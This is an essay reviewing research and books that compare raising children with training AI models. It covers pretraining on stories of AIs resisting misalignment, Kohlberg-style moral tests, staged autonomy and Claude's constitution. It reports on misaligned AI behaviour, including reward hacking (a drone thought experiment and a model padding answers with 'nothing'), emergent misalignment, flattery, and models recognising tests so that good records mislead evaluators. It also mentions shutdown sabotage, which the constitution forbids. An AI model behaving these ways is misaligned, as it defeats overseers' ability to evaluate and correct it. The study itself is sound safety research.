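Removing the bad examples resembles the "purely negative" education that Rousseau wanted for Emile. This removal helped, but good examples helped much more. Many of the good examples are stories in which an AI considers doing wrong and decides against it, so the model also learns what the temptation looks like.

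The effect partly survived later training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training and then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on good stories chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, after the same post-training, the model trained on bad stories also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

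They also tested whether the good stories have to come early. Some models were given them only in the last 1 per cent of training before post-training, and were given about a tenth as many. After post-training, these models made the misaligned choice 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for models given such stories throughout. Before post-training, the late stories had the larger effect. So the stories matter a good deal, but there is little benefit in starting them from the first token, at least in these models.

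*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that the best time to introduce safety material depended on how the model generated its answers. The researchers added the material at different points in pre-training, then fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics, which can weaken a model's safety. Models given the material from the start were safest with one way of generating answers, but with the standard way, the best time to introduce it was after about 20 per cent of pre-training, when a model has already read a good deal of ordinary text.

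How long the values last also depends on what the model learns next. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pre-training is much more robust. But in *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers gave one model with 8 billion weights documents about compassion for animals between pre-training and fine-tuning. The compassion survived training in programming but faded considerably under training in helpfulness. The researchers think training in compassion and training in helpfulness compete for the same parts of the network. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also describes mixed findings from other studies. In some, the values persist through reinforcement learning, while in others they tend to disappear when the model learns to reason at length, or weaken when somebody puts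 the model under pressure.

Early good examples also did not protect Tice and colleagues' models against emergent misalignment, so later training on bad examples could still change them. The models were small, the researchers trained only one of each kind, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a day of work. Within those limits, the evidence supports exposure to good examples as a method shared by human and machine education, but it doesn't support the claim that values must come first, and it shows no sign of a sensitive period for values.

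These studies don't separate the effect of a first-person narrator from the effect of the content, so testing model raising itself would need another experiment. A developer could present the same facts and statements of value to one model as the experiences of a single "I" and to another as ordinary articles. If the first model kept its values longer through later training, the first-person presentation would have helped.

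### High marks in moral reasoning

Parents judge their children's moral development partly by how the children explain their choices, and Kohlberg turned this into a test with his interviews. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models six dilemmas, including one about a man who could steal a drug for his dying wife. Other language models assigned the answers to Kohlberg's stages of moral development.

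| Stage and typical reason | Models' answers | Typical human answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoiding punishment | 0% | about 5% |
| 2. Self-interest | 1% | about 10% |
| 3. Other people's expectations | 3% | about 15% |
| 4. Law and social order | 10% | about 50% |
| 5. Rights and social contracts | 55% | about 15% |
| 6. Universal principles | 31% | about 5% |

Even the smallest model mostly answered at Kohlberg's stages 5 and 6. Nearly a third of the models' answers were at stage 6, which Kohlberg eventually dropped from his scoring manual because so few of the people he interviewed reached it. It would be surprising if those answers came from real stage 6 reasoning. Kasat and colleagues think the models have learned to talk like people with mature moral judgement, which they call "moral ventriloquism". Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, appealed to high principles but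 chose actions that fit a lower stage better. In most models, though, reasons and choices broadly agreed.

Some of their arguments are weaker than others. They find it suspicious that a model's stage hardly changes from one dilemma to the next, but Kohlberg's theory predicts this consistency, because a stage is supposed to organise all of a person's moral thinking. Real people vary more than the theory allows. They also attribute the high scores to alignment training. But all 13 models had undergone post-training, and the type of post-training made no significant difference, so the effect could equally come from pre-training on philosophy and on published discussions of these dilemmas. The judges were also language models with similar training, and may favour language like their own.

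The more basic objection is that each of Kohlberg's stages is a step in a person's development. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) says that models "have no childhood" and treats their answers about the stages as self-description. A person at stage 5 has normally reasoned in the earlier ways and found them inadequate. A model could learn to write about social contracts before, after or while learning to write about punishment, and testing only the finished model cannot show the order.

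Even people's high scores can be misleading. In 1983 Nicholas Emler and his colleagues gave students a written test based on Kohlberg's theory, then asked them to take it again as a political radical would. Conservative and moderate students scored higher the second time. They had not matured in between, and must have known how a radical would answer. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) uses the same kind of test on models, and notes other criticisms of Kohlberg, including that his stages favour individualistic cultures and neglect the role of emotion in moral judgement.

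The tests therefore don't support any of the three senses in which Kohlberg's theory might apply. Researchers could test for a shared pattern by giving dilemmas to versions of a model saved throughout training, as Liu and colleagues did with simpler skills, and recording the choices and the reasons. The dilemmas would have to be new, because a model may have read hundreds of essays about the man and the drug. If the model's reasons moved through the stages in order and its choices changed with them, it would have something like moral development, though perhaps only because the harder arguments take longer to learn.

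## Raising an AI as one raises a child

Parents decide whether a child can walk to school alone by watching how she behaves, not by testing her moral development. They allow her a little more each year and take some of it back if she gets into trouble. Several writers, and at least one AI company, have suggested treating AI systems in a similar way. They disagree about who the parents are and how much of parenthood to copy.

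### Care as an answer to alignment

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, points out that people have always had an alignment problem: how to get another intelligent being to want what they want. The obvious solution for a machine, having it work out people's goals and serve them, is difficult because people often don't know their own goals or act against them. Someone who wants to write an article may spend the morning scrolling through bad news, and a machine watching him would have to guess which he really wanted to do.

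A fixed goal also goes out of date. Each generation grows up in a slightly different world, so children must be able to revise what their parents taught them. Caregivers pass on their values, but they also give children a protected place to try out new ones. Gopnik contrasts this with a contract, in which each side gives something up to get something. A father expects nothing in return from a newborn and treats the baby's interests as partly his own. She concludes that if autonomous AI ever appears, people will have to care for it and help it form its own goals, as the owners do in Chiang's novella.

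She was writing when GPT-3 counted as an impressive language model, and she thought autonomous robots were far off. Her argument gives a good reason not to make obedience the final aim. It is less helpful as a training method because, as in the detached lever argument, a baby is born ready to respond to care and a machine may not be. Societies can also survive children who reject their parents' values, since each child is one person among millions, but if a model rejected its developers' values, every copy would do so at once.

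### The public as parents

In *Raising AI*, De Kai (2025), a computer scientist who helped pioneer translation software for the web, describes everyone as a parent of AI. He is thinking largely of the systems that choose what people see on YouTube and social media. These systems learn from what people click on, so he tells readers that "we are the training data" and should behave like role models.

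De Kai also compares these systems to attention-seeking children. A video maker called Caolan learned that YouTube's system would choose his controversial videos over more balanced but duller ones. De Kai grants that the system's motives are not a child's, but he finds the behaviour remarkably similar. The comparison sensibly suggests ignoring an outrageous video as one might ignore a tantrum, because an angry response may encourage both. It also suits these systems better than chatbots, because they keep learning from their users, while a chatbot's weights ordinarily stay fixed.

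*Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of De Kai's book, accepts the comparison with raising a child but argues that De Kai is wrong to treat users as the parents. Parents control a child's early surroundings and take responsibility for her, and users can do neither for an AI system. Someone who "likes" a wider range of videos changes his own feed but hardly affects the system. In the reviewer's version, the engineers who train a system are its early parents, the companies that deploy it are its later parents, and the users are its neighbours. De Kai wanted readers to press technology companies through something like parent-teacher associations. Ten months after publication, the reviewer found that the link for joining led to a newsletter subscription page. Organised users might still influence a company, but that would be more like politics than parenting.

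### Shah's three stages

The information scientist Chirag Shah (2026), in *Raising AI*, proposes something closer to a policy. (He is not the Shah who wrote about foundation models in cognitive science, and his book shares only its main title with De Kai's.) He rejects both containing AI with rules and restrictions, and releasing it widely so that many people can find its flaws. Containment works on a toddler until she learns to walk. Openness can expose errors, but it doesn't give a system values. Parents have a better method, he argues, which is to release autonomy in stages:

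- **Conformity:** people impose strict rules while the system's abilities are narrow.
- **Consultation:** they explain and negotiate as its abilities broaden.
- **Collaboration:** they treat it as a partner once it surpasses them in some fields.

Shah maps these stages onto the path from narrow to general AI and offers a nine-year plan. He denies that AI is a child, conscious or owed rights: "I'm borrowing the method, not the sentiment." Shah (2024) was less careful in the earlier *Lessons from Parenting to Build Better AI*, writing that an AI becoming general "grows a form of consciousness". His newer position is easier to defend, because the method might work whether or not the AI is conscious.

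But the method still needs evidence. Shah says people have refined parenting for a few hundred thousand years, but that experience is with children. His earlier essay linked the first stage to authoritarian parenting, which demands obedience without explanation. It also noted that many people consider authoritative parenting, which combines firm rules with warmth and reasons, the most effective style. If so, it is unclear why the reasons should wait until the second stage. Language models also never really had a narrow first stage, since even one that can barely follow instructions can write about law, cookery and football.

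Shah illustrates how rules fail with the story of a military drone that would lose points for killing its operator, so it destroyed the operator's communication tower instead. He admits that accounts differ on whether this was a simulation or a thought experiment. The officer who told the story later said it was a thought experiment, so it is not evidence of what a machine did. The same problem did occur with the model that padded its solutions with the word "nothing" to collect reward, but the researchers solved it with a better reward formula and did not have to consult the model.

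### A gifted six-year-old

Amanda Askell, who wrote most of Claude's constitution, has compared her work to suddenly realising that your six-year-old is "a kind of genius". She says you have to be honest with such a child, who will see through any bluff. In this comparison, the AI is as new to the world as a child but can understand more, which implies that its trainers should give it reasons from the start.

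In the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), Askell describes how Anthropic uses the constitution in training. A model writes conversations where the document might be relevant, then reads the document and works out what it recommends, and the results can serve as training examples. In reinforcement learning, a model can compare several answers and judge which best fits the constitution, and that judgement becomes the reward. A parent who explains a rule has to hope that the child accepts the explanation, whereas training adjusts a model's weights to fit the document whether or not the model would call its arguments convincing. Anthropic says it does not want Claude's safety to depend on Claude accepting its reasoning.

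If the comparison with a genius holds, a model should learn less from a bad reason than from a good one. The small Llama model that generalised from documents about American cheese evidently did not need a good reason, but it was not capable enough to be compared to a genius. A developer could repeat the experiment on a much larger model, make some of the explanations deliberately weak, and see whether the model generalises less well from those.

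Anthropic also notes that it has much more influence over Claude than parents have over a child and that, unlike a parent, it has a commercial incentive that might affect the traits it encourages. In the podcast, Askell also compares Claude to a new employee who needs to know what the job is, and to a traveller whom people like everywhere even though he doesn't pretend to share all their values. Using several comparisons is probably safer than using one, because a child, an employee and a traveller owe other people different amounts of obedience.

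### What staged autonomy assumes

Giving autonomy in stages suits children partly because their abilities and character tend to grow together. A sixteen-year-old can do more than a six-year-old and has usually learned more restraint, since both develop over ten more years of living with other people. The law can therefore use age to decide who may drive. A model has no comparable age, because training on mathematics may improve its proofs without making it more honest. Its abilities are also uneven. Gemini 3 Pro Preview can write computer programs, which few six-year-olds can do, but it did worse than six-year-olds on simple visual puzzles. No single stage describes such a system, so a developer has to decide task by task what to allow.

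Anthropic's new constitution, published in early 2026, for example, widens Claude's autonomy in this selective way. An earlier version was a short list of principles, many borrowed from sources such as the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The new one leaves far more to Claude's judgement. Anthropic's reason is that Claude is capable enough, like an experienced professional who doesn't need a checklist. But the constitution leaves decisions about retraining Claude or shutting it down to people, because nobody can yet verify that a model's values are good enough. Claude may object to such a decision but must not sabotage it. Askell told Rozenshtein and colleagues that these limits could change with better tools and more trust.

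Parents learn about a child's character from what she does when she thinks nobody is looking, and small children are bad at noticing that somebody is. Models are sometimes good at it. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told safety researchers it thought they were testing it. This is not cheating, and a model that mentions its suspicion at least warns the testers. Still, it makes a clean record harder to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share f of situations, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share r of tests. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is

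(1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ

If f is 5 per cent, a model that recognises no tests has a 0.6 per cent chance of passing 100 of them, while one that recognises 90 per cent of tests has a 61 per cent chance. Passing all 100 would therefore be strong evidence against the fault in the first model but weak evidence in the second, and a developer who ignored this would trust the second too early. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. To check this, a developer would need tests that Claude can't recognise.

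The journalist Sigal Samuel asked Askell how sure she was that she was shaping Claude's character, and not just a character it pretends to have. Askell answered that she wanted "more and better science around this". Claude had earlier urged Samuel to ask whether Askell was proud of it. That request alone can't show whether anything in Claude depends on the answer. It sounds like a child hoping for approval, but Claude's training text must have included many examples of that, and Anthropic also trains Claude on a document that mentions parents raising a child.

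People also normally trust somebody who stays around, but Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only four months later. Trusting the new version on the old one's record is like hiring a man because his brother was a good worker. Each version also runs in many conversations at once, so it can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone corrects it. A model is easier to trust than a teenager in one respect, because test results from March still apply in June if its weights haven't changed. But over nine years, developers would replace their models many times. The company and its methods might last that long, so people could trust the company instead, though it would have to earn that trust.

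In many countries, parental authority ends at eighteen, however immature the child still is, because an adult has a right to run her own life. Shah doesn't claim such a right for AI, so his last stage lacks the usual justification. He could reply that people will lose control of very capable systems anyway. That is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that a system is fit for freedom. Anthropic promises to try to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, but sets no date. It also has a financial reason to decide early that Claude is trustworthy, because it can sell more work from a model that needs less supervision.

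### Mistakes the comparison encourages

Parents can often wait for a phase to pass, because a child keeps growing and learning without anyone planning it. A released model that flatters its users will probably keep doing so unless somebody changes its weights or instructions. The next version won't necessarily be better, even if it is larger. Among the models tested on abilities that Piaget studied in children, the larger ones tended to be worse at working out what others can see. A developer who expects a larger model to be more mature may be disappointed, because its training may not include anything that produces maturity.

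Parents also have a fair idea of how a child will respond to a lesson. Someone who predicted a model's response to training in the same way would not have expected emergent misalignment, or that calling a model evil during training can limit this misalignment.

The comparison can also shift responsibility from the maker to the model. People don't usually hold parents responsible when their adult child commits fraud. If a company describes its model as a young adult who made a bad choice, people may excuse the company in the same way, although it chose the training text, the rewards and the release date. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2026) cites a related argument by Jessica Dai that treating AI as a human-like moral agent makes it harder to hold anybody accountable for the harm it does. A company could use the comparison more honestly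 by accepting the responsibility that parents have for a small child, but it would then need a separate argument for ever giving that responsibility up.

### How human comparisons narrow research

Ibrahim and Cheng are mainly concerned with what researchers fail to try when they think of models as people. They first measured how often scientific abstracts describe systems in human terms. Their method hides the name of the system in a sentence and has a language model estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

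A = log(P(he or she) / P(it))

A positive score means that a human pronoun fits better. In computational linguistics, the share of abstracts with at least one sentence with a positive score rose from 5 to 11 per cent between 2007 and 2022. The score only measures wording, and a researcher can write that a model "knows" something without believing that the model is humanlike. Ibrahim and Cheng therefore also examine five assumptions behind the wording.

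| Area | Human-like assumption | Where it has helped | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Human ways of working suit models best | Reasoning step by step in words | Reasoning in the network's internal numbers |
| Alignment | A safe model should reason about human values | Training on human preferences, constitutions | Detailed specifications for each role |
| Evaluation | Tests for people can measure models | Exams and multiple-choice questions | Tests built around models' own weaknesses |
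| Explaining behaviour | Human-like behaviour has human-like intentions behind it | Describing errors as "hallucination" or "deception" | Treating the behaviour as role-play |
| Use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Chat windows | Structured forms and suggested inputs |

People's assumptions about what a model is can affect how they try to correct its flattery. Someone who sees a flattering model as a timid person may try prompts about independence and self-assertion, as a parent would try to build a shy child's confidence, whereas someone who sees it as a text predictor would look for the training examples and phrases that make agreement likely.

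Models often solve more problems when they write out their reasoning step by step, but they may not be thinking the problems through as people do. Ibrahim and Cheng cite work in which examples made of random tokens helped as much. They also describe a method that feeds the network's internal state back into it without turning that state into words. A researcher who thought all reasoning had to be verbal would never have tried this. Developers still have a reason to keep written reasoning even if another method scores higher, because people can read it.

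Some of their examples are weaker. They treat splitting text into pieces of words as a human-like approach and recommend splitting it instead into bytes, the units in which computers store text. But the usual methods choose the pieces largely by counting how often sequences of characters occur, which is not how children learn to read.

Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to notice when they assume a model is like a human, and to try approaches that don't assume it as well. They would still keep human comparisons, which they credit with step-by-step prompting and with fine-tuning models to follow instructions. They also accept that some human terms may be inevitable for systems trained on human writing.

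### A test for borrowed theories

Rejecting every human comparison would also be a mistake. Without such comparisons, there would have been little reason to expect that a rule given with an explanation would generalise better than one given without a reason, or that grouping the examples in a prompt would help a model find a simple pattern. Both predictions have held in the experiments so far, but it is hard to know in advance which comparisons will hold.

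A short test can help a developer judge whether a theory about raising children applies to a model. The developer identifies the mechanism that makes the method work in a child, derives a prediction that would be false of a model without that mechanism, then changes the training to see whether the prediction holds.

Shah's stages could be tested this way. Suppose children acquire judgement by making small decisions and living with the results, and only then are ready for larger ones. If models learn in the same way, a model trained first on strict rules, then on explained rules, and finally on decisions of its own should handle serious and unfamiliar situations better than a copy trained on the same material in mixed order. A developer could train both and compare them in situations that neither recognises as a test.

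If the two did equally well, the order of the stages would have added nothing to what the model learned. Releasing a model gradually could still be wise, because people would find its faults while it could do little harm. But test pilots already take this approach with new aircraft, so the case for it doesn't depend on a theory of childhood.
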